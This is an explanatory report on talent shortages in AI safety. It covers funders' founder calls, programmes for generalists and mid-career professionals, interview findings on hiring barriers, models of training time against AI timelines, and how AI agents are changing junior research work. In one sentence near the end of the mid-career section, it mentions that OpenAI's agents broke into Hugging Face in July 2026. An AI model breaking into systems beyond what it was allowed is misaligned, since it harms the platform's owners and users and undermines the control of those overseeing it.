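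*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Its author guessed that people start a few tens of organisations a year and that perhaps only a few turn out to matter. There might be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

The best evidence of a shortage comes from the funder Coefficient Giving. In December 2025, its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* said that most of the activities the funder wanted to see had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. That could mean there were too few capable founders, or that capable people didn't know what Coefficient Giving would fund.

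Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders launched in September 2026, may help to settle this. It lists projects that the funder wants, and offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. It also encourages founders to budget for competitive salaries. If good proposals remain rare even on these terms, a lack of founders will be a much more likely explanation.

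The funder also approaches people itself. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is a Fields Medallist, and most potential founders are harder to identify.

### Programmes for generalists and founders

| Programme | Whom it looks for | What it provides | Results by early December 2026 |
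|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | Ambitious generalists, especially early in their careers | Three months in Berkeley with mentors and a project budget | 27 people in the first cohort, no job figures yet |
| MATS founding and field-building track | Founders, field-builders and general managers | Weekly guidance from people who have built organisations | First cohort due to finish on 4 December |
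| Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab | People who want to start an organisation | Advice, contacts and help with finding money | New organisations, but little evidence about how they compare with others |

Kairos and Constellation opened the Generator Residency in June 2026. Residents spent the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project alone or in a group. Kairos recruited mainly among organisers of effective altruism and AI safety groups, so the first cohort did little to address the complaint about other movements.

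*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the work of one cohort of residents. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and used their answers to design a course for people who had become managers without training. Bryan Sukidi built a directory that lets organisations share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. Two residents worked as chiefs of staff, one of them for a new organisation. More than half of the cohort worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. Those projects may be useful, but a year in an ordinary management job would be stronger evidence that a resident can keep an organisation running.

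The residency aims to have most of its job-seeking participants in full-time roles at "impactful organizations" within 12 months, so the first cohort's results should be known by late August 2027. It would be especially useful to know whether participants filled jobs that employers had previously been unable to fill.

The MATS track is aimed at people with more experience. One mentor wants applicants who have helped scale a start-up, spent five years at a leading consultancy or run an AI safety programme, and who are strongly motivated to prevent a loss of control over AI. Another mentor, at BlueDot, cares more about hard work and clear communication than about background. Most projects involve starting something new, so the track is a less obvious choice for someone who would rather manage an existing team.

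Incubators are meant to give founders a path like the one researchers already have. Kidd told Haimes that a researcher can publish a good paper and get a reference from a well-known supervisor, but that a founder has no equally clear way to win a funder's trust. Catalyze Impact, which Kidd advises, and Seldon Lab try to provide one. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people usually need some credibility to get into an incubator, and that in AI safety they mostly gain it through research. Unless incubators accept other kinds of experience, they will keep choosing founders from among researchers.

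## Recruiting people in mid-career

Mid-career recruits enter the field with years of professional experience gained elsewhere. An organisation that can't find a manager among former research fellows, for example, can look for one in another profession. The early talent programmes mostly served students and recent graduates, but from 2022 some recruiters set out to reach older people. Successif, a careers charity, announced this as its strategy. The change of direction 80,000 Hours made in 2025 can look similar in hindsight, but it did not announce such a strategy.

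### What recruiters announced between 2022 and 2025

By June 2022, effective altruism had begun to turn towards people in mid-career. *Mid-career people*, posted on the EA Forum by then, told experienced professionals who liked the movement's ideas that there was plenty of enjoyable, well-paid work for them. Its author and Claire Boine set up a website to offer them careers advice.

In the same year EA Pathfinder, later renamed Successif, began to support mid-career and senior professionals. It offered mentoring, workshops, peer support groups and help with finding openings. At first it covered high-impact work of any kind, and in autumn 2023 it added services for AI safety and governance. In *Join our AI program*, Successif explained that it considered it essential to bring in people who already had careers, because the dangers of AI might arrive sooner than people had thought. By October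 2024 it was concentrating on AI safety and had a concierge service for senior professionals, according to the EA Forum's entry *Successif*. In *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, Successif counted over 400 advising sessions with more than 200 people, though these figures don't show how many of them found jobs.

At about the same time, Open Philanthropy widened eligibility for a grant programme it had launched in 2020 to pay for graduate study. The programme was originally called "early-career funding". In *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition funding program*, Open Philanthropy dropped "early-career" from the name and explicitly opened the grants to people later in their careers. It had announced the changes by 19 December 2023, when Hazell (2023) called them recent in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*.

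This widening was deliberate, but Open Philanthropy still expected graduate study to account for a large fraction of the grants. It recommended $6,725,013 for career development and transitions from 2022 to 2024, according to its *Support for career development and transitions*, and that total covers students as well as experienced people. Its $318,000 grant to Consultants for Impact in June 2024 is better evidence of interest in people who already had careers. Consultants for Impact, which advises current, former and future management consultants, received the money to try out a fellowship for changing careers. Longterm Wiki's *Consultants for Impact* reproduces the grant's terms.

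80,000 Hours ran a headhunting service from 2018 until January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023. 80,000 Hours (2025) gave three reasons, none of them about age: it now knew more potential candidates, there were more jobs to fill, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes with quick results.

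80,000 Hours made a larger change on 20 March 2025, when its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would put its new effort into AI. He and his colleagues thought that companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence by 2030, and that laws and norms were still open to influence. 80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on other problems but write few new ones, and would be more selective about listing jobs in other fields. It also planned to do more headhunting and to directly approach more people who seemed right for particular roles.

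The announcement contains no stated preference for experienced recruits, but a reader can easily infer one, because a charity that expects powerful AI within five years has good reason to look for people who can start work soon. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours was offering advice to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. But its marketing staff were also planning to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries.

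80,000 Hours (2026) still includes both groups in its strategy, and usually targets people aged 18 to 45. Its website is aimed mostly at the younger end of that range, and its careers services at the whole range. Its staff think that younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things, while older people can often contribute sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, a software engineer close to 50 said that most of the charity's advice seemed to be for younger people. The adviser replied that organisations were always asking for experienced staff.

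Probably Good, another careers charity, helps people who want to do good in any cause. In 2025, 80,000 Hours named it as one of the organisations that could help readers whose interests lay outside AI. High Impact Professionals, like Successif, specifically advises experienced people.

### The case for experienced recruits

The strongest reason to recruit people in mid-career is the shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes. People hired from outside could ease the shortage immediately.

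This argument applies only to some people in mid-career. A communications director with twenty years' experience can train other communications staff, but can't supervise someone learning to study the inside of an AI model. A professor of machine learning probably could, and Open Philanthropy's examples of people it might fund included one taking a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, argues that experienced people are also easier to find and much easier to vet. Because they have a proven body of work, it says, recruiters can look up who has done well in a profession and approach those people directly, rather than wait for them to apply.

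A good record predicts success better in some jobs than in others. Someone who has run a finance department for ten years can very probably run another, but a successful airline lobbyist may not be good at explaining AI risk to a senator. The organisers of Lateral Workshop, a programme for experienced professionals, found that candidates often misjudged what was useful, relying on specialised technical knowledge that mattered little in AI safety when their experience of dealing with people would have been more valuable.

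Some vacancies require many years of experience. Lateral's organisers collected recent examples, including Apollo Research's search for a head of communications with seven or eight years of senior experience, and a search by Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, for a chief operating officer with closer to ten. A programme for recent graduates, however good, can't give its participants that much experience. Lateral's organisers also wanted people who had run organisations of more than 30 staff, had deep connections in Washington, or knew cybersecurity well.

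### Why the usual fellowship suits them badly

A mentored research fellowship makes sense for a graduate with little to lose. For someone with an established career, it means resigning, earning much less for about three months, and then looking for a job that may not exist. For example, a professional who earns $200,000 a year makes about $46,000 in twelve weeks. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is $19,200, so they would lose about $27,000 in pay, partly offset by free housing and meals. A higher stipend would reduce that loss, but spending the next six months looking for work would cost them another $100,000, nearly four times as much.

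Applying to many employers helps less in AI safety than it would in a bigger field. Lateral's organisers pointed out that rejections are correlated, because AI safety is insular and employers tend to look for the same things. If ten employers each had a 10% chance of hiring a candidate and decided independently, the candidate would have a 65% chance of at least one offer. If they all judged the candidate in the same way, the chance would stay close to 10%.

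Experienced lawyers and managers are also at a disadvantage because most fellowships select for research skill. They have no clear alternative. Lateral's organisers described an operations specialist's route as taking a BlueDot course and then getting hired "somehow". Professionals also have no equivalent of the university groups where students can learn the field's habits and vocabulary. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, by an editor with fifteen years' experience in Russian-language media, adds that language can widen the gap, since the existing routes seem designed for young, English-speaking academics.

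Fellowships can work for experienced people if the terms are different. Horizon pays its senior fellows a full professional salary for a year. They still have to find a permanent job afterwards, but they can show an employer a year of relevant work, and they haven't spent their savings.

### Interviews with experienced applicants

In 2026 a small team published two rounds of interviews about how people enter AI safety from other professions. The first round focused on employers. The team approached about 20 organisations and based its findings on seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from groups in field-building and governance. In the second round, it interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven people who led organisations or worked in recruitment. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as technology,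 law, government and health care.

Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five had started their own projects, such as consultancies, after months of trying to enter the field.

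Nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see, and three organisations had trouble interpreting experience from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side said that questions about values in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as by asking which events a candidate had attended. Someone who has spent fifteen years in a ministry could care deeply about AI risk and still do badly on such questions. One reader with more than 20 years in public health had heard several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, even though public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information.

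Hiring was also slow. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Employers received too many applications to read carefully, with one organisation getting 670 for a single post. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet some posts stayed empty for months, and several candidates thought employers were more afraid of hiring the wrong person than of hiring nobody.

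Employers had some reason for their caution. One found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in paid or trial work, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. In the first round, however, an organisation described hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The two cases suggest that employers should test experienced candidates on real tasks and worry less about whether they already know the field.

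These interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong, but they don't reliably show how often it does, and the figure of three grants or fellowships is not a success rate. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the first article, which was about barriers to entry, so people who had faced them had more reason to respond. The team also didn't separate those who had already found work from those still looking.

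One interviewee suggested copying a former American scheme, the Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of basic skills such as writing and analysing a problem. Those who passed could work in any federal agency for two paid years while both sides decided whether to continue. A shared assessment would spare candidates from proving the same skills to each employer. Such a scheme would be harder to organise in AI safety, because dozens of independent organisations would have to accept the result and someone would have to fund the two years.

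### From invitation to introduction

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes four steps. A recruiter invites people based on their achievements, introduces them to the field at a short workshop, helps them get a grant to fund their career change, and connects them with an employer or a co-founder. Different organisations have tried each step, but nobody has yet reported on a group that went through all four.

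Praxis, a workshop for champion debaters in August 2026, is the clearest trial of the first step. Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn organised it during the Generator Residency. They used competition results to identify the best debaters of recent years and invited them directly, without taking applications. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* gives the expected attendance as 40, including 20 national champions from 2009 to 2026. The most recent champions may well have been students, so Praxis tested recruiting people on their record more than recruiting them in mid-career.

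Several other short programmes took place or opened at about the same time, with different ways of choosing people.

| Programme in 2026 | How people got in | Planned or actual participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis | Invitation based on competition results | 40 leading debaters | 2 days, after some reading | To interest people who were new to the field |
| Lateral Workshop | Application, with referrals welcome | Mid-career and senior professionals | 3 days | To help people who knew the basics find a role |
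| Context Week | Application | 24 people, some already in the field | 4 days | To study the risks and plan a career |
| Longitude DC Intensive | Application | 15 technical AI safety professionals | 8 days | To prepare them for American policy work |

Participants in Praxis first read material such as *AI 2027*, a scenario about how powerful AI might develop, then spent two days in talks and discussions with people who worked in the field. The proposal recommended that such a workshop cover a broad range of topics, because a programme devoted only to technical alignment would lose people who find that subject boring but might be alarmed by the idea of AI-assisted biological weapons. It also recommended leaving out disputes between schools of thought in AI safety, because anyone who left with enough interest would learn about them later.

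Lateral's organisers planned to spend more time on practical obstacles. Besides talks and one-to-one meetings, they promised information about typical salaries and grants, help working out where each person's experience might be useful, and online check-ins after the weekend. They paid for travel, food and accommodation. BlueDot's four-day experiment was closer to a seminar. According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, participants read primary sources, debated assigned positions, and got feedback on memos they wrote about their career options.

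Some recruiting events don't require a weekend away. allai.events' *Bay Area Experienced Operators -> AI Safety Mixer* lists 71 attendees for an evening in San Francisco on 3 September 2026, where AI safety organisations described the staff they needed in areas such as finance, law and recruiting. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* runs meetups and working sessions where mid-career professionals can try real problems alongside people in the field. People can attend either without quitting their jobs, and the Studio also lets the professionals and people in the field see how they work together.

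The third step is funding. BlueDot offers career transition grants, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still runs the programme it widened in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people at any career stage. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title gives examples of possible recipients, including a management consultant who wants three months to explore and apply for jobs, and a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 500 words each, a short budget and a résumé, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks.

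That is far less work than many job applications in the field. A hesitant professional who receives a grant also learns that somebody in the field believes in them. But these grants are normally one-off, so they pay only for the job search. In the earlier example, a grant of six months' salary would cover the $100,000 cost of looking for work, after which the person would be in the same position as any other applicant.

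For the last step, the proposal would pair a manager who could carry out a plan with advisers or a co-founder who already knew what the field needed and could help choose a worthwhile one. People who have advised such newcomers have similarly suggested that an experienced outsider team up with a younger person who has contacts in the field but could not raise money for an ambitious project alone.

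The best available figures on introductions to employers come from 80,000 Hours' headhunting. The charity sends a hiring manager a list of promising people, but doesn't assess them or persuade them to apply. Between 2023 and its review of September 2025, it carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. The true number may be higher, because hiring takes time and employers don't always report the result. In 15 of the 24, the employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering.

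This is a modest result for each search, but searches now need much less staff time. Each one used to take two to five hours, whereas with a language model staff could produce a list in as little as five minutes of their time. At the old rate, 20 searches would have taken 40 to 100 hours, which is still reasonable for one good appointment. 80,000 Hours didn't know whether the automated lists were as good. According to its *Half-year update*, by the end of 2025 it had decided to put its staff's effort into a few excellent searches for leading organisations. The update also reports 647 "strong new leads", people whom a hiring manager had not known about and chose to contact. The charity doesn't say how many of the leads or appointments were in mid-career.

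The workshops have fewer results to report so far. After Praxis, the organisers were still guiding interested participants towards jobs and helping them apply. Some hiring processes lasted eight months, so few participants could have been hired by December. Lateral's organisers supported their choice of format with stories from people who had attended similar events early in their careers. One organiser thought a student retreat had brought their own involvement forward by three months. Such stories are weak evidence of how a weekend event affects people in mid-career with financial commitments such as a mortgage.

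Praxis could provide unusually good evidence if its organisers repeated it. Because they work from public records, they know who qualified for an invitation as well as who came. If there were 80 suitable debaters and 40 places, they could choose 40 at random and check a year later how many people in each group worked in AI safety. Programmes that rely on applications could do the same among applicants of similar quality, but they would have to turn away people who had asked to come.

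### What the obstacles might be good for

A commenter on the proposal doubted that recruiters should remove every obstacle. The commenter argued that someone who gives up a good salary for an uncertain future in AI safety has shown real commitment, while a recruit who gets a grant and help with each application may only be curious. The commenter cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that a fence should stay up until you know why it is there, and also doubted that organisers could tell before a workshop which participants shared the field's aims.

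In 2023, Successif limited how much it published about AI safety jobs because it didn't want to help people with no interest in doing good compete for them. Recruiters who want more experienced applicants can therefore still see a need to filter them.

The same commenter conceded that family responsibilities can stop even very committed people. Whether someone can accept a pay cut depends on their savings as well as their dedication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 professionals are interested and 50 of them are truly committed. The financial risk puts off 40 of the uncommitted and 20 of the committed. The share of committed people among those who remain rises from 50% to 75%, but the field loses 20 of the 50 committed people. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage an uncommitted recruit would do, and an uncommitted head of an organisation would do more than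 an uncommitted accountant.

Employers could test commitment without requiring applicants to quit their jobs. Lateral required applicants to know the basics of AI safety and explain why the risks worried them, which takes a few evenings of reading. Employers in the first round of interviews disagreed about how much they needed to test for commitment. Some thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had shown enough. Others considered commitment most important because they could teach a new colleague the rest. The interviewers warned that both groups might assume that people who didn't know the field's vocabulary didn't care.

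The commenter was also sceptical that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could prepare an experienced professional reasonably well. They thought it might be enough for someone in operations, who could pick up the rest at work. They agreed that a short event can interest people enough that they go on to learn more by themselves, but they didn't think newcomers would easily understand the field's internal disagreements alone. They thought a person could memorise each side's beliefs in an afternoon, but that most people would need help to see a problem from the perspective of someone with very different assumptions.

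Employers also disagreed about how much background in AI safety a senior hire needs. Several said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to acquire. One thought that a good project manager without a background close to research would struggle as a research manager, and another thought seniority mattered more. The need for background depends largely on the job, and is greatest for grantmakers and founders of new organisations, because they have to decide which research matters. The proposal's fourth step is meant to address this by giving founders partners who know the field, though founders with poor judgement may also choose poor advice.

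Choosing people for their talent at persuasion adds another risk. The commenter admired many debaters but wondered whether they might argue very convincingly for the wrong strategy. The commenter was more hopeful that Praxis would spread concern about AI through the debating world over the following years than that it would produce many recruits immediately. Counting the participants who change jobs would not measure that effect.

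The commenter's broadest objection was to haste. The commenter accepted that if AI systems were about to start improving themselves rapidly, it could be right to take in recruits whom the community would otherwise want to know better, even if this did lasting damage to its culture. But the commenter wanted people to make that decision consciously. CEA had similar fears of dilution when it was much smaller. The proposal's author saw more danger in waiting. The author thought that more people than ever had become interested in AI safety since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the field should be ready to receive them.

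Being ready would require both employers and recruiters to change. Lateral's organisers acknowledged that each organisation may be wise to avoid risky senior appointments, even if the field suffers when all of them do so. Workshops and grants can bring good candidates to an employer, but they don't make the employer more willing to hire someone unfamiliar. If recruiters invite hundreds of professionals before employers become more willing, many will probably end up like the seven interviewees who felt they could not go on.

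## Shortening the time from first contact to useful work

A senior professional may need only a few weeks to learn enough about AI safety to start work, whereas a first-year student may need several years. This difference matters more or less depending on a recruiter's timelines, meaning their estimate of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work. A recruiter who expects this within a few years has good reason to favour people who can contribute quickly and to shorten the training for everyone else.

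### Years left after training

A simple model treats the arrival of powerful AI as a deadline after which a person's work no longer counts:

contribution = yearly output × (years until the deadline − years of training)

If the training lasts longer than the time left, the contribution is zero. The table compares two invented routes into the field.

| Years until the deadline | Work after six months' training | Work after four years' training | Yearly output the longer route needs to match the shorter one |
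|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 years | None | No amount is enough |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 1 year | 4.5 times as much |
| 10 | 9.5 years | 6 years | 1.6 times as much |
| 15 | 14.5 years | 11 years | 1.3 times as much |

With three years left, the four-year route leaves no time for work. With fifteen years left, the six-month route allows 14.5 years of work, only 32% more than the 11 years the four-year route allows. Four years of training could easily make a researcher a third more productive, so the longer route might well be better in that case.

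Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more years than it takes to earn a degree. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that transformative AI is likely a decade away. He also warns against taking a single date from a forecast and ignoring the range around it.

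Uncertainty about the deadline can change which route is better. Suppose a recruiter thinks that three years and fifteen years are equally likely. The six-month route then provides 8.5 years of work on average and the four-year route 5.5, so the longer training has to raise yearly output by about 55% to match it. That is demanding but possible. It would be impossible if the deadline were certainly three years away, because the training would not finish in time. The recruiter may still want to give the short deadline extra weight, because a world with little time to prepare is probably in more danger.

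The model leaves out several things. Many doctoral students do useful work before they finish training. A person who trains quickly still needs a job and usually a supervisor, so a shorter course achieves little if the graduate then spends a year applying for jobs. Some people also have to become senior enough to supervise the rest, and a field that gave everybody six months' training would soon run short of supervisors. There may also be no single deadline, because AI may take over some tasks years before others.

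### University groups with a deadline

Short timelines are particularly awkward for organisers of university groups, because most of their members are students with years of training ahead of them. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) collected advice for these organisers, mostly from a three-day organisers' workshop in Berkeley that January. It argued that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of current remote jobs.

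The post quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By his figures, a student who began a four-year degree in January 2025 had a 56% chance of graduating after it arrived. But he also gave a 24% chance that it would arrive after 2035, which would leave the same student at least seven years to work. Forecasts can also change much faster than a student can change degrees. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for a narrower milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones.

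The strategy mainly recommended focusing on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful difference within two or three years. It advised organisers to contact them and their professors directly, run selective courses, and prefer small gatherings of well-informed people to large events. It suggested that students with technical skills who couldn't contribute to technical research within three years consider governance, where the author thought there was less to learn before reaching the cutting edge.

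One commenter thought the strategy overstated the advantage of graduate students, because people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work. Undergraduates might therefore look more promising over two years. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither had figures, but the commenter identified a real weakness in using stage of education to estimate how much more training someone needs.

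The strategy also advised organisers who did useful research to protect their time for it, because the most impactful careers to come out of these groups had often been the organisers' own. Another commenter regretted much of the time spent starting a university club, and thought that direct work had since achieved significantly more. Both contradict Bergal's multiplier argument. New students would find no group to join if every capable organiser took the advice, so the strategy also recommended training successors and writing down how everything worked. Its reasons for keeping a group going included the possibility that timelines would be longer, and the possibility that students would become distressed about AI, which could make emotional support the group's most important function.

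Georgia Tech's student group made some of the same changes. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group's introductory course received over 160 applications in 2024–25, but fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members. The organisers planned to spend less time teaching new undergraduates, partly because of AI timelines and partly because the students would soon learn the same skills elsewhere. They would put more effort into assembling strong research teams, with Georgia Tech professors as mentors and experienced organisers as research managers. More than 30 students answered a call for researchers that April, and six projects were under way over the summer.

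The group had also found some work that beginners could do almost immediately. When the US government asked for comments on its AI plans, about a dozen members spent three weeks researching and writing them. Public policy students and staff took part directly for the first time, and the effort grew into a working group on governance. Writing the comments let members quickly test whether policy work suited them, though nobody knows whether officials used the comments.

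An organiser at the University of Chicago defended the slower approach. The group there gives very inexperienced students their first research project, which the organiser thought could bring a job in AI safety forward by about a year, though the whole route would probably still take at least three years. In the model, cutting training from four years to three adds no years of work if the deadline is three years away. It doubles the years of work, from one to two, if the deadline is five years away, but adds only 9% if the deadline is fifteen years away. The Chicago programme is therefore most valuable at intermediate timelines, and the organiser recommended planning for a deadline at least five years away.

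The organiser admitted to thinking short timelines much less likely than most other organisers did, and suspected this had influenced the argument. The students who took short timelines most seriously tended to drop out of university, as three at Chicago had done, and those who stayed had more reason to plan for the longer term.

### How BlueDot shortened its route

BlueDot Impact can change its programme more easily than a university can change a degree. It has run its courses every month since 2025, so someone who becomes interested on a random day waits about two weeks on average for the next one to start. If courses started three times a year, the average wait would be two months.

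The hours of study have not fallen. The seven-week course of 2021 took about 25 hours of reading and discussion, and BlueDot's AGI strategy course takes 30. An intensive version can save a newcomer several weeks, but the course was never the slowest part of the route. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect to spend about a year learning skills and looking for a job, and to find work through people more than job boards.

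BlueDot's advice to newcomers deals with the rest of that year. BlueDot tells them to pick a problem they would like to solve and start working on it, without first looking at what vacancies exist. Someone who does this doesn't have to wait for an employer and may produce work that an employer can judge. But as MichaelA had noticed in 2021, it is hard to choose a worthwhile problem without knowing much about the field.

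Newcomers also need money to live on. BlueDot's quickest funding is its Rapid Grants, which pay up to $20,000. An application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* gives an average decision time of five days. Earlier in 2026, when the scheme had paid out $50,000, BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* raised the maximum to $10,000 and invited applications from people in the BlueDot community who already had concrete work in progress. By November, the scheme had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, averaging about $3,200 each, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. Anyone can now apply, and the money can pay for time to explore or begin something new.

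The average Rapid Grant would cover only a few weeks' living costs in an expensive city. For people ready to work full-time on entering the field, BlueDot has larger career transition grants, averaging about $63,000. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* says these generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, because for most people a degree isn't the most direct route to useful work. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy widened its own career grants in 2023, it expected graduate study to take up a large part of them. A PhD takes longer, but many of the senior researchers who now supervise newcomers learned to do research during one, and a field that stopped paying for doctorates would need another way to train their successors.

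BlueDot also awards seed grants for the first six to twelve months of a new project. By November it had made 19, worth $1.5 million. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, mentors would-be founders at MATS. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* describes a plan for fellows to spend one or two weeks deciding what to do and the rest of the fellowship doing it. One suggested project is to persuade a particular group, such as mathematics olympiad winners or members of elite military units, to commit fully to AI safety. Fellows planning a company would finish with a first strategy for recruiting a team and raising money.

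All these grants pay people to start sooner, but the totals don't show what the recipients produced. BlueDot asks transition grant recipients to report their results and may follow up later. It could use those reports to compare how long different kinds of recipients took to produce work that others in the field used.

### Can newcomers keep up with AI?

Bergal responded to worries about short timelines by saying that many newcomers do useful work within a year. One of her examples was Max Nadeau, who had three weeks to learn the material for a teaching assistant's post at a machine learning bootcamp. The post led to an internship at Redwood Research, and he now makes grants at Coefficient Giving. But he had already learned practical machine learning at university. Bergal was describing what she had seen, and didn't say what share of newcomers progressed as quickly.

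A commenter on her post was much less hopeful. The commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who started serious study or work in AI safety over the following year would be below "intelligence escape velocity". These people would start behind the best AI systems in research ability and learn more slowly than the systems improved, so they would never catch up. The commenter expected AI to outdo top human experts by 2028, and would already have started to give less priority to the early stages of the funnel.

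Someone replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety came from their research. They thought most of it came from helping others understand AI and its stakes, and some from building tools that could help governments or companies cooperate. They added that talent programmes attract very able people, who will use AI to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge, so nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful.

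The first commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but still expected newcomers to need some minimum knowledge of AI safety. Without it, someone managing a group of AI agents could soon lose the job to another agent. A third commenter said that weak researchers might also struggle to find mentors, because established researchers would gain little from working with them.

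Both sides can use the earlier model if each kind of work has its own deadline. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI will take over routine experiments in two years and policy advice in six. Someone who trains for one year to run experiments can then do one year of work, while someone who trains for two years to give policy advice can do four. A programme therefore has to consider how long the work will last as well as how fast it can train people to do it.

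This favours policy only if people remain better than AI at policy work for longer. Personal trust and legal authority may protect some policy jobs, since a senator may want to hear from a person even when an AI system could write an equally good briefing. They offer less protection to the junior analyst who drafts the briefing.

### What happens to junior work

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 were already seeing technical jobs change. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than junior ones. They noticed and corrected an AI system's bad program designs, while junior engineers often accepted them and built on code that someone later had to rewrite.

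AI may therefore raise the standard new employees have to meet, even though it makes each task easier. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff to do technical work, and more people who could direct AI systems or work well with others.

Recent progress suggests that the change could come towards the early end of that range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. A supervisor might once have given a junior colleague such tasks as a morning's or a day's work.

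The agents' success rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development. Outside evaluators also see rapid progress, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

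An agent that succeeds 46% of the time still leaves people with a lot of work. A team with 100 tasks that each take a person three hours would need 300 hours to do them without the agent. If checking each of the agent's attempts takes half an hour and a person redoes every failure from scratch, the team spends 50 hours checking and 162 hours redoing 54 tasks, for a total of 212 hours, or 29% less. But this saving depends on the checker being able to tell which attempts failed, and the MATS interviewees thought that juniors were worse at this.

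If juniors lose the routine work, they also lose one way of learning to check it. An employer could train them by having them review agents' work alongside a senior colleague, but that would require more supervision, which AI safety organisations are already short of.

### What employers ask of newcomers

Evidence on junior hiring in AI safety comes mostly from what employers say they want rather than from hiring counts. In a survey that Barnes and Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours, described in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), several of the 38 leaders said that talented people, or people with one to three years' experience of a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get a job, except in technical AI research. One to three years of general policy experience also seemed to be enough for an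 AI policy role.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026) found that employers wanted people who could "hit the ground running". Most had fewer than 50 staff, so they had little room for people who needed a lot of help. They wanted new staff to lead work independently and to care deeply about AI risk. They did not require years of experience in AI safety, which few people have, and some would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career. But BlueDot's examples of suitable candidates had led engineering teams, published as recognised experts or worked directly with government.

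BlueDot told readers that lack of knowledge about the field was the biggest barrier for capable people and recommended its own 30-hour course, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The 80,000 Hours survey gives the conclusion some independent support. In both cases, though, a short course is enough only because the applicant has already spent years learning another skill. A lawyer or an engineer may be able to enter the field within months, while a student without such a skill still has most of the training to do.

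Neither set of interviews shows that employers have stopped hiring juniors. Coefficient Giving has had success with grantmakers hired straight from university or soon after, which suggests that some juniors can take on responsibility quickly when an organisation has time to teach them.

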